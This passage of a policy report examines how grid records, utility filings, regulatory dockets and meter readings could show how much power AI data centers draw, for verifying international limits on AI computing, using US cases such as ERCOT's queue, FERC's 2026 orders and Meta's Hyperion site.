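# Grid records, utility filings and installed meters as evidence of how much power an AI data center uses

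## Power, energy and what a verifier needs to know

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of chips designed for training and running AI models. Several researchers have proposed that states agree to limit such computing. An agreement like this would need verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes as how one party gains confidence that another is keeping to the rules, usually by catching breaches. The verifier is the party that does the checking, normally a rival state or an international inspectorate. It could check electricity use, among other things. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that five included power monitoring as a way to detect hidden facilities.

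As of early December 2026, no agreement that limits AI computing by power is in force. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but the Reuters report mentions no limit on computing or power (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same summit, President Trump spoke against global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The nearest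 recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have AI companies disclose how they divide their computing between uses and have an independent auditor check the figures. Nearly all existing electricity records therefore come from people with other purposes, such as billing customers, planning power lines and keeping the grid stable.

### Why electricity

A chip computes by switching very large numbers of transistors, and each switch uses a little energy. Since the chip does no mechanical work, almost all of that energy turns into heat. In a modern site, as Ostrovsky (2026) describes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the server racks and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. A site that draws 100 megawatts from the grid has to remove roughly 100 megawatts of heat the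 whole time, or its chips will overheat and shut down.

An AI data center needs large power and cooling equipment. The research organization Epoch AI catalogs these sites, and its *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which lowers high-voltage power to a level the site can use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers become economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt computing facility can fit into about 2,000 square meters. An array of towers beside such a small building would be unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have cooling towers.

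Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a state could hide a site: putting it underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. These measures only change where the heat goes. The site still needs as much electricity, which is the main reason to treat power as evidence in its own right, alongside pictures of the buildings.

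### Capacity, draw and the other units

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured here in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

A data center with a 100 MW grid connection has a capacity of 100 MW, the most power the connection can carry by design or contract. Its draw, the power it takes at a given moment, is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at large AI sites is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If the site averages 70 MW, it uses about 613 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year. At full capacity it would use 876 GWh, so an analyst who mistook capacity for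 average draw would overstate the site's energy use by more than 40%.

The load factor is average draw divided by peak draw over a period. If the site's draw peaked at 90 MW that year, its load factor was 70/90, or 0.78. This is easy to confuse with the 70% of capacity in the previous paragraph, but the two differ whenever an operator reserves more capacity than it ever uses. A high load factor means that draw is fairly steady, with little difference between day and night.

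IT power is the part of a data center's power that servers, storage and network equipment use, excluding cooling and other overhead. For a site at peak operation, Epoch AI divides total facility power by 1.4 to get IT power, then by 1.14 to get the power of the AI servers alone, then by 1.53 to get the power of the AI chips inside them. A site drawing 100 MW would therefore have 71 MW of IT power, with 63 MW going to the AI servers, including 41 MW for their chips. The ratios come largely from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs for one generation of its hardware, and real sites will differ.

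Power usage effectiveness (PUE) expresses the overhead as total facility energy divided by the energy that reaches the IT equipment, usually over a year. The 1.4 above is a *peak* PUE, a ratio of capacities, and Epoch AI expects it to be slightly above the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. If the example site has a yearly PUE of 1.3, about 472 of its 613 GWh reach the IT equipment. PUE varies between operators. Epoch AI cites a 2025 average of 1.09 across Google's data centers and an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, reported by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. If the site used 613 GWh in total, 563 GWh would reach the IT equipment at Google's average and 426 GWh at the Uptime Institute's. A verifier who has only the meter reading at the fence therefore faces an uncertainty of about a third in the energy used for computing, before trying to convert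 megawatts into a number of chips.

### From the power plant to the server hall

A power plant's generator typically produces electricity at 10 to 25 kilovolts. A transformer raises the voltage to between one hundred and several hundred kilovolts, because a line loses less energy when it carries the same power at higher voltage. The transmission line ends at a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage. A large data center often has a dedicated substation. The revenue meter is at or near this substation. It is accurate enough for billing and marks the boundary between the utility and its customer. Beyond the meter, the power passes through the site's switchgear, more transformers, and battery-backed supplies that bridge short interruptions. It then reaches the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low direct-current voltages that chips use.

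Records arise all along this path, and some arise before any power flows.

| Point on the path | What the record holds | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | The capacity that the customer asks for or reserves | Utility, grid operator, sometimes a regulator |
| Power plant | Output of each generator, fuel burned | Plant owner, grid operator |
| Transmission line and substation | Flow through each line and transformer, often every few seconds | Grid operator or utility |
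| Revenue meter | Energy delivered in each interval, commonly 15 minutes to an hour | Utility and customer |
| On-site generation | Output of the site's own turbines and batteries, fuel delivered | Site operator |
| Server hall | Draw of each room, row or rack | Site operator |

The paperwork at the top of the table records capacity, which the site may not fully use for years, if ever. A reading from a line or substation measures actual flows, but it includes the neighbors' power use unless the data center is the only customer there. The revenue meter is the first point where a record shows one site's total draw, provided the site has no other source of power. Nobody can trace a particular megawatt-hour from a plant to a customer, because power from all plants mixes on the network. A contract between a data center and a distant wind farm is a financial arrangement and is weak evidence of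 how much power the data center draws.

### The energy balance

Electricity does not accumulate in wires. The power that enters any part of a network must equal the power that leaves it plus the losses on the way, which are mostly heat in lines and transformers. Where there are batteries, the power that goes into charging them counts too:

P_in = P_out + P_loss + P_storage

Engineers can draw the boundary wherever they have readings. Suppose a substation without batteries supplies the example data center and a nearby town. The data center's meter shows 70 MW, the town's meters add up to 88 MW, and the expected losses are 3 MW, which together match the 161 MW measured on the incoming lines. If somebody had altered the data center's meter to show 50 MW, 20 MW would be unaccounted for. The gap alone would not identify the cause, because a broken meter, theft or an unmetered building would produce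 the same result, but it would give an inspector a reason to investigate.

The check has limited resolution. If engineers know the losses only to within 1 MW, it could miss a 1 MW computing site. A party that controls every meter around the boundary can also defeat the check by adjusting all the readings together so that they still balance. A verifier therefore needs at least some readings that the other side cannot alter.

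On-site generation can also hide power use from the substation balance. If the data center still uses 70 MW but gets 30 MW of it from its own gas turbines, the utility's meter shows 40 MW, the incoming lines show 131 MW, and the balance still adds up. Every reading is accurate, yet the grid's records miss 30 MW. To detect it, an inspector would have to draw the boundary around the data center itself and count the turbines as an input. Wasil and colleagues mention the extreme case of a data center inside a power plant. Its computers can draw power before it reaches the meter that records the plant's sales to the grid, and the most likely sign is that the plant burns more fuel than those sales explain.

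### Declared sites and hidden sites

A verifier wants to know whether a declared site draws as much power as its owners declared, and whether there are any undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, between checking declared uses of AI computing and ruling out undeclared ones. Electricity data is much better suited to checking declared sites than to finding undeclared ones.

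At a declared site, the verifier knows where to look, can list the power lines that enter and can compare a reading with a stated figure. Errors come from the meters and the overhead ratios, and engineers can estimate their size. The main remaining problem is whether the readings can be trusted, which is why Baker and colleagues include power meters among the sensors that states might install under an agreement. Even an accurate reading would not show what the chips were computing.

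Hidden sites quickly become harder to find as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW around the clock. A utility can see a load that large, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, the largest of up to 500 MW. At 1 MW, the facility resembles a large hospital, a hotel or a cold store. At 100 kilowatts, it is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the permitted amount of computing falls. They also consider concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale", because an owner can generate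 power off the grid.

Because of this difficulty, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them and relying less on finding secret data centers. They also say developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many locations, so sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could act as one. With chips like the H100, each site would draw around 5 MW, which is below the roughly 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

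Their argument is persuasive for chips not yet made but weaker for those already sold, where electricity can at least help to set a bound. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody can trace about a million AI chips to an owner. At about a kilowatt each, including overhead, those chips would need around 1 GW if they all ran at once. That is roughly the size of the largest known AI data center, which Epoch AI puts at 1,037 MW of IT power. A single hidden site of that size would be very hard to supply unnoticed, but two hundred sites of 5 MW would be easier to hide.

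### Who is looking

Observers differ in how much of this evidence they can get. The public (journalists, researchers and local residents) has permits, company statements, commercial satellite images and whatever regulators publish. Epoch AI has used these sources to catalog 96 AI data centers, which it estimated on December 3, 2026 to hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Measurements of power consumption are scarcer. Researchers have had to reconstruct consumption from insufficient primary data, according to *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

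The host state, where the facility is located, is in a far stronger position. It can order a utility to hand over meter readings, require operators to file reports and send inspectors to the site. These powers may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. Under a treaty, however, the host state is the party being checked, and it may own the data center, the utility or both.

The treaty partner needs the evidence most and has the least direct access to it. It can use national technical means, which a state uses to collect information remotely without the other side's permission, but any other access depends on the agreement. Wasil and colleagues class power monitoring as national technical means, since a state could steal grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as requiring the utility's cooperation, which they see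 as a serious limit between adversaries. For routine verification, their view seems more realistic. A state may well obtain a utility's load data through espionage, but it could hardly show the data to an inspectorate without exposing its source, and it would have to consider whether the host state had altered the data before they were stolen.

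## Connection requests, supply contracts and regulators' case files in the United States

Records of an American data center begin years before it draws any power, when its developer has to ask a utility for a connection. The utility, the regional grid operator and sometimes a regulator each open a file on the project. State commissions regulate sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and the transmission of power between states. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a separate grid for most of Texas, largely outside FERC's authority.

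These files are the earliest evidence a verifier could get about a planned site, but many of the projects in them never go ahead.

### From first inquiry to first measured peak

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a new campus (the figures here are invented, but the steps are typical). The developer first asks a few utilities whether they could supply the site and how soon. The inquiry doesn't commit either side to anything, and the public can't see it because the utility keeps it in its own customer records, often under a nondisclosure agreement.

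A formal connection request follows, giving the location, the megawatts wanted in each year and technical data about the equipment. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and other parts of the state, requires an intake form and a study fee for any new data center or expansion of 25 MW or more. The request then joins a queue, and outsiders usually see only the queue's total.

Next, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network and look for lines and transformers that would overload. Their report lists the upgrades the site would need, with a cost and a date for each. They might find that the utility can supply only 240 MW until it finishes a new line. The developer, the utility and the grid operator hold the report, though parts of it can appear in public transmission plans. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois,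 lists planned projects online with their cost and status. The list does not identify which projects large customers made necessary, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

If the developer still wants the site, it pays a deposit or provides a bank guarantee so the utility can order equipment. The rules for calculating the deposit are normally public, but the payment is not.

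The supply contract then sets the capacity, how much the load may grow each year, the length of the commitment, a minimum bill and an exit fee. AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP (2025), told PJM that its new contracts could run for 12 years or more and that minimum demands had risen above 80%. With an 80% minimum on 240 MW, the developer would pay for at least 192 MW however little it used. Many such contracts stay private. Others go to a state commission for approval, and the public may then get a version with the sensitive figures blacked out.

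Energization is when the utility connects the site to live power, after the grid operator has approved it. The first building may need only a fraction of the contracted amount. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers start with much lower loads and reach their full demand only after expanding. In our example, the revenue meter's highest reading in the first year might be 90 MW. The utility and the customer have that number, but it almost never becomes public.

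The same campus appears in the records as 300 MW, 240 MW, 192 MW and 90 MW. All four figures are correct, but only the 90 MW figure describes power the campus used.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

A grid connection can take longer to get than the data center takes to build, so a developer has reason to apply in several places and build wherever power arrives first. If the developer files three requests for 300 MW each, the queues will show 900 MW for a single 300 MW campus. Other developers request more than they need, to leave room for expansion, or reserve a place in the queue before they have a tenant.

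These requests affect official forecasts. According to comments cited in FERC's order, the Chicago utility ComEd asked PJM to allow for 11 GW of future large-customer demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. In Texas, ERCOT's preliminary forecast from April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record of 85,508 MW set in August 2023. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reported that large projects accounted for over 250,000 MW of the forecast. A verifier who took such a forecast as evidence of computing would count many data centers that have not been built.

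The Texas legislature tried to deal with duplicate requests in Senate Bill 6, which it passed in 2025. The law covers new customers of 75 MW or more. Each must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The law also sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 and requires customers to describe their backup generators.

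The disclosure rule should help the utility and ERCOT discount some duplicate requests, but it does not cover all of them. A developer with one request in Texas and another in Ohio does not have to mention the one in Ohio. Two landlords may also be competing for the same AI company as a tenant, and each can truthfully report a single request. In both cases the queues count one future data center twice. The rule does little to help the public identify duplicates, since ERCOT publishes its queue as totals.

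### How AEP Ohio's pipeline shrank

Many connection requests to AEP Ohio disappeared once they started to cost money. Data centers in central Ohio drew about 100 MW in 2020 and around 600 MW in 2024, according to company testimony quoted by POWER Magazine. The utility's pipeline of proposed data centers grew to more than 30 GW. In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the company to create a separate tariff, or set of rates and terms, for data centers.

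Customers in the central Ohio queue had 45 days to pay a one-time fee for a formal study, and the fee cut the pipeline by more than half. By the September 8 deadline, AEP Ohio (2025) had received requests to study 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 MW, about 360 MW per site. The contract terms then cut that total by more than half again. In February 2026, the company told the regulator that customers had signed for 5,642 MW under the new tariff, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

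AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, though The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that critics were not convinced. AEP also told PJM, in notes on its load forecast, that a lack of transmission capacity was preventing customers from signing contracts. Some of the missing 7 GW may therefore be real demand that the local network could not carry, and that demand may reappear in another utility's queue.

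The same notes show that a forecast can be only loosely tied to particular projects. AEP could not say when the waiting customers would connect, so it assigned all their load to 2030. PJM's staff then asked AEP to spread the load over three years to better match the likely pace of line construction.

Signed contracts can also far exceed actual draw. In February 2026, AEP Ohio had contracts with data centers for nearly 18 GW, including agreements from before the tariff. That is about 30 times what data centers in central Ohio drew in 2024, though the comparison is rough because the dates and areas differ and many of the buildings do not exist yet.

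### Requested, approved and observed load in Texas

ERCOT is unusual in publishing figures for both ends of the connection process. In slides for a state Senate hearing on July 29, ERCOT (2026) reported about 474 GW of large-load requests as of June, around 90% of it from data centers. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* gave the total for late May and called the details of the underlying projects "hazy". The increase of 36 GW in roughly a month equals more than 40% of the Texas grid's record demand.

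ERCOT has allowed far less load to connect. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides into a dataset, lists 9,042 MW as approved to energize in March 2026 and 3,883 MW as observed in operation.

| Status in ERCOT's records | Load | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 474,000 MW | June 2026 |
| Approved to energize | 9,042 MW | March 2026 |
| Observed in operation | 3,883 MW | March 2026 |

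Observed load was 43% of approved load and less than 1% of requested load. Sites fill up gradually, and some approved sites have not yet started operating, so the gap between approved and observed load is not a sign of wrongdoing.

Even the observed figure overstates what the sites draw together. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines it as the "all time non-simultaneous peak", which means ERCOT adds up each project's highest reading, whenever it occurred. Two sites that peaked at 100 MW in August and 80 MW in January would count as 180 MW, even if their combined draw had never passed 150 MW. The 3,883 MW is therefore an upper limit on what these projects had drawn at any one time up to March 2026, and their average draw was lower still.

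Texas has since begun to check who is behind the requests. ERCOT had planned to study large projects together in a first group called Batch Zero, because its earlier process was designed for 40 to 50 projects and could not handle 225 new requests. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that do not disclose their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid. ERCOT suspended the batch study and, as Interconnection.fyi reported, stopped authorizing large loads to energize until it had verified the projects.

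Texas grid officials told the state regulator that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with about 200 GW of future demand (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). That is an average of 670 to 800 MW per project, close to the size of the largest AI data centers now operating. Developers seem unlikely to build most of them. By September the audit had grown to a survey of more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT was aiming to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

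Texas could require disclosure before connecting a project and delay the project while it checked the answers. A foreign verifier could do the same only if an agreement allowed it.

### FERC's 2026 orders

Outside Texas, the rules for large connections differ between utilities, and many are in internal procedures that outsiders cannot easily consult. On June 18, 2026, FERC moved to change this by opening six parallel cases on regional grid operators' tariffs. Each operator had to show why its tariff was still fair or explain how it would fix the problems FERC had identified. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC chose separate reforms for each region over a single national standard, which could lead to inconsistent rules.

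In the PJM case, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. It left out sites that share a connection with a power plant, because a separate case covers them. The definition counts all of a site's connections together, so a developer could not get under the 50 MW threshold by splitting one site between several connections. Two separate sites of 40 MW would each fall below the threshold.

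The order's findings are preliminary, but they indicate what the record might contain in future. FERC asked PJM to justify having no rules that require each applicant to disclose similar pending requests for the same customer, pay a nonrefundable fee and meet stricter financial or construction milestones as its project advances. Such rules should remove some of the speculative load from the queue. Once a site was running, the customer's electricity supplier would have to send PJM hourly forecasts and live measurements, which would give PJM much better data on individual sites than it has now. A formal service agreement would record these duties.

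The public would get less information. FERC has proposed that PJM post the total large load that customers have requested in each pricing zone, along with the grid upgrades needed for each request and their estimated cost. The list would not name the customers. Still, an outsider could sometimes match an upgrade to a site. For example, if PJM listed a new high-voltage substation for a single request in a rural county, and satellite images showed one data center under construction there, the customer would be fairly easy to guess.

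Under FERC's orders, states still regulate retail sales to large customers, decide who may sell to them and control where they build. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The supply contract, which fixes a site's capacity, will therefore usually remain in a utility's files or before a state commission.

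The final rules were still unsettled in early December. FERC (2026) had given PJM until November 16 to respond, and five grid operators filed proposals that month. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) compares the proposals. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants in a single year-long review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). FERC had suggested that studies of large loads take no more than 60 to 90 days.

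### A case file: Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana

Some data centers are so large that the utility needs new power plants to serve them. In many states, a regulated utility must first convince the state commission that the plants are in the public interest, because its customers may have to pay for them. The case file, called a docket, can hold thousands of pages of applications, expert testimony and correspondence. It is often the most detailed public record of a single data center's power supply.

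Docket U-37425 of the Louisiana Public Service Commission concerns Hyperion, the AI campus Meta is building in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana. The utility Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas-fired plants and new transmission facilities to serve the campus. The plants total 2,262 MW, according to Energy Central's *Entergy CEO expects data centers to drive 13% near-term annual sales growth*.

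The public file includes an August 2025 motion in which Entergy Louisiana (2025) identified the site's location, an expected investment of at least $10 billion and the customer, a Meta subsidiary called Laidley LLC. S&P Global reported that the contract runs for 15 years and sets minimum bills to cover the full cost of the three plants, as well as a fee for leaving early. The fee would not cover the project's full cost, because Entergy and the commission's staff could not get Meta to agree to that.

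However, the public version leaves out the number a verifier would want most, the data center's estimated load. In April 2025, two expert witnesses filed public versions of their testimony, Devi Glick for the Sierra Club (*Direct Testimony of Devi Glick*, 2025) and Catherine Kunkel for two other nonprofit groups (*Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*). Kunkel explains on the second page that the plants would serve an estimated load from Laidley's data center, but the number of megawatts is redacted.

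An outsider can try to estimate the site's peak demand from the size of the three plants. Utilities keep some generating capacity in reserve in case a plant fails. If Entergy had sized the plants to meet the site's peak with a 12% reserve, that peak would be about 2,020 MW. This is only a rough guide, because the reserve is an assumption, the plants will feed the whole network, and Entergy's older plants could supply part of the load.

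The estimate would also have gone out of date quickly. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Hyperion could grow to 5 GW. Entergy later proposed seven more gas plants, totaling 5,200 MW, for the same site, according to *Entergy seeks to boost power capacity for Louisiana’s Meta AI data center*. If the commission approves them, the gas plants meant for Hyperion will total 7,462 MW, more than three times the capacity in the original case.

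The Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), the groups for which Kunkel testified, asked the commission to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case or dismiss the application. They argued that they could not get the evidence they needed unless Meta took part. They lost because, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, a need for information was not enough to force a company to join. Meta therefore did not have to answer the other parties' questions about its load forecast, which was central to the case. The groups then asked the commissioners to review the ruling.

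The Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) approved the application in open session on August 20, 2025, after a discussion that fills almost 90 pages of the transcript. Ownership of the site changed around the same time. According to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, a new company named Beignet Investor LLC holds 80% and Meta holds 20%. After that change, a search for data centers majority-owned by Meta would have missed one of the largest.

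Regulators can request information that the public doesn't get to see. In another Entergy docket, the commission's staff asked for the company's latest load projections with each addition identified, and named Laidley. The request is in the online library of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). An answer would give the state only a forecast for each large customer. Cases like Hyperion's are about whether to build power plants, and they normally end before there is any consumption to measure.

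### Trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and shell companies

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Data center companies argue that their power demand meets this test. A rival who knows a site will take 500 MW from next June can estimate how many chips it will hold and when they will start running. Suppliers and landowners can also raise prices when they learn how large a project is.

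A utility that makes such a claim normally files two versions of a document, one complete and one redacted. The commission issues a protective order that lets the other parties' lawyers and experts read the complete version if they promise to keep it confidential. An expert like Kunkel can therefore analyze a figure that is redacted from the public version of her testimony. The practice continues in Entergy's later cases. Burgess (2026), a witness for the same two groups, also filed a separate public version of his testimony.

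Developers commonly ask utilities, landowners and local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements during the first talks about a site, before there is a case file to redact. Residents may not know that anyone has asked for power until the developer announces the project or needs a public permit. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, objected to this kind of secrecy in comments to FERC, arguing that consumers and state regulators have a right to know who is seeking large connections and what service they want.

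Shell companies make the records harder to search. A developer often sets up a new company, whose name doesn't identify its parent, to buy the land and sign the supply contract. The reasons include concealment and limiting the parent's liability. Critics of the Hyperion settlement worried that its customer protections would be hard to enforce because the contract was with Laidley instead of Meta. Whatever the motive, two requests from one company can look unrelated to a verifier, and a site can change hands without any change in the chips inside it.

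A treaty partner would at first see the same redacted pages as the public. An agreement could let a few named inspectors read complete contracts and load forecasts under a duty of confidentiality, as expert witnesses already do under protective orders. The inspectors would still have to trust that the host state had given them every contract.

### How well each document bounds actual draw

Few of the documents above provide both an upper and a lower bound on the power a site draws. A verifier needs an upper bound to check that the site is within a limit, while a lower bound could prove that its owner declared too little.

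| Document | Upper bound on draw from the grid | Lower bound on draw |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Weak: the developer can ask for more later | None: the site may never exist |
| Engineering study | Fairly good, if it gives the ratings of the equipment | None |
| Supply contract | Good, while the customer keeps to it | None: the minimum bill is only a payment |
| Approval to energize | Good, if it specifies the approved load | None: the site may not have started |
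| Application for new power plants | Weak: other plants can also serve the site | None |
| Highest meter reading | Exact for the period it covers | Exact: the site drew this much at least once |

Adding up the equipment ratings in an engineering study can overstate a site's load, because large sites usually have spare equipment to keep them running when something fails. For example, a substation serving a 300 MW load might have three 150 MW transformers, one of them in reserve, for a total of 450 MW. The contract may set a lower limit than the equipment does, but a customer can exceed the contract's limit more easily than it can overload a transformer for months.

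The minimum bill is the easiest item to mistake for a measurement of power use. Our developer would owe money for 192 MW once its full contract terms applied, which would give it a strong reason to use that much. It could still draw only 20 MW if its chips arrived late or its tenant went bankrupt. But the bill is good evidence that the developer expects to use a lot of power, so the contract is far more credible than a connection request.

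The 240 MW contract would allow the developer's campus to take up to 2,102 GWh from the grid in a year, but a highest meter reading of 90 MW means that it took no more than 788 GWh. A verifier with only the contract would have to allow for almost three times as much computing as the grid supply could have supported.

The upper bounds apply only to power from the grid. If the campus also had 100 MW of gas turbines behind the meter, it could use 340 MW without breaking its supply contract. Evidence of the turbines would have to come from other sources, such as their air permits.

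The documents also cover only customers big enough to need special treatment. AEP Ohio's data center tariff starts at 25 MW, FERC's suggested definition at 50 MW and Senate Bill 6 at 75 MW. A 5 MW site is far below all three, so its utility would have a service agreement and a meter for it but little reason to treat it differently from any other business customer. The documents are therefore most useful for locating large sites early and setting an upper bound on how much power they could take from the grid, but can do little to rule out a network of small sites.

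## Compulsory reporting of data center electricity use

A 5 MW site is too small for the special connection procedures, but a reporting law could cover it. Such a law could also require sites to report how much energy they have used, which connection files rarely show. The European Union has required reports since 2024, but the United States has no such national rule in operation. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed an annual survey of data centers on November 27, 2026.

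EIA already runs ten surveys of organizations that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). On one, Form EIA-861, each utility reports its yearly sales to broad classes of customers, such as homes, businesses and factories. A data center's consumption is normally counted in the total for businesses, along with that of shops, offices and hospitals, so national figures for data centers come from models.

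### The Berkeley Lab model

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research center in California, produces one of the main estimates. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put the consumption of all US data centers in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 192,000 GWh. That was 4.7% of the country's electricity. They did not add up meter readings. They estimated how many machines were running and how much power each one used. In simplified form:

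E = PUE × Σ (N × P × 8,760 hours)

N is the number of machines of one type in service, and P is the average power each one draws over the year. The sum covers every type of server, storage device and network equipment, and PUE accounts for the overhead.

The lab estimates the number of servers (N) from shipment data supplied by market research firms. These firms often estimate the revenue from AI chips and divide it by an estimated average price. The lab adds up several years of shipments and removes machines after an assumed lifetime (five years for AI servers). This method gives 30.9 million servers in US data centers in 2024, including 4.2 million with AI chips.

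P depends on a server's rated power, how much it draws when idle and how busy it is. For 2030, the lab assumes 80% utilization for servers that train models and 20% for servers that run finished models for users (inference). It also assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If power rose linearly with utilization, an inference server rated at 10 kilowatts would average 3.6 kilowatts. The same server would average 5.1 kilowatts if its utilization were 30% and it drew 30% of its rated power when idle.

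Smith and colleagues changed such assumptions one at a time to see how much they mattered.

| Case | Change from the reference case | US data center use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 649 TWh |
| Fewer AI chips | 15% fewer shipped | 578 TWh |
| More custom AI chips | 15% more of these shipped | 664 TWh |
| Shorter lifetime | AI servers last four years | 590 TWh |
| Busier inference servers | Idle power and utilization at 30% | 782 TWh |
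| All low assumptions together | | 521 TWh |
| All high assumptions together | | 843 TWh |

The full range equals 9.5% to 15.3% of forecast US electricity use in 2030. The 133 TWh difference between the 649 TWh and 782 TWh cases matters most to a verifier, because both cases contain the same equipment. Even a perfect count of chips would not reduce that difference, but meter readings from a good sample of inference sites could.

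The model's estimates for past years are also uncertain. The lab's new figure for 2024 is at the low end of the range it published two years ago, mainly because the market researchers have since reduced their figures for AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. The lab also had to assume that every custom AI chip in the world goes to the United States, because it had no data on how many go elsewhere, although Google, for example, rents out computing on its own chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Since the model cannot reliably place chips in the right country, it cannot be used to estimate the electricity use of a particular building.

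Other estimates differ widely from Berkeley Lab's. According to Canary Media, an annual review from the Energy Institute, an industry body, put US data center consumption at nearly 313 TWh in 2025. If Berkeley Lab's total grew at a steady rate from 2024 to 2030, it would have been about 235 TWh in 2025, a quarter lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA), using a method much like Berkeley Lab's, projected about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than the lab's reference case.

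Converting energy into capacity adds more uncertainty. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of their grid connection capacity on average, so 649 TWh would require 148 GW of connections. At 70%, the middle of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, the same energy would require 106 GW. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has documented the true share well.

### An estimate for 403 large sites

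For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led team (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) started with a list of 675 sites bought from Baxtel, a company that tracks data centers. Hyperscale data centers are the largest class, typically run by or for a big cloud or internet company. The team matched the addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a public map, and checked each match against aerial images. It obtained floor areas for 403 sites and left out the rest.

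Baxtel had a power capacity for 397 of the 403. For the other six, the team trained a statistical model to predict capacity from floor area, climate and grid region. It then multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by a load coefficient, the assumed ratio of average draw to capacity. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, so with the central coefficient of 0.58 the total comes to:

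403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 TWh

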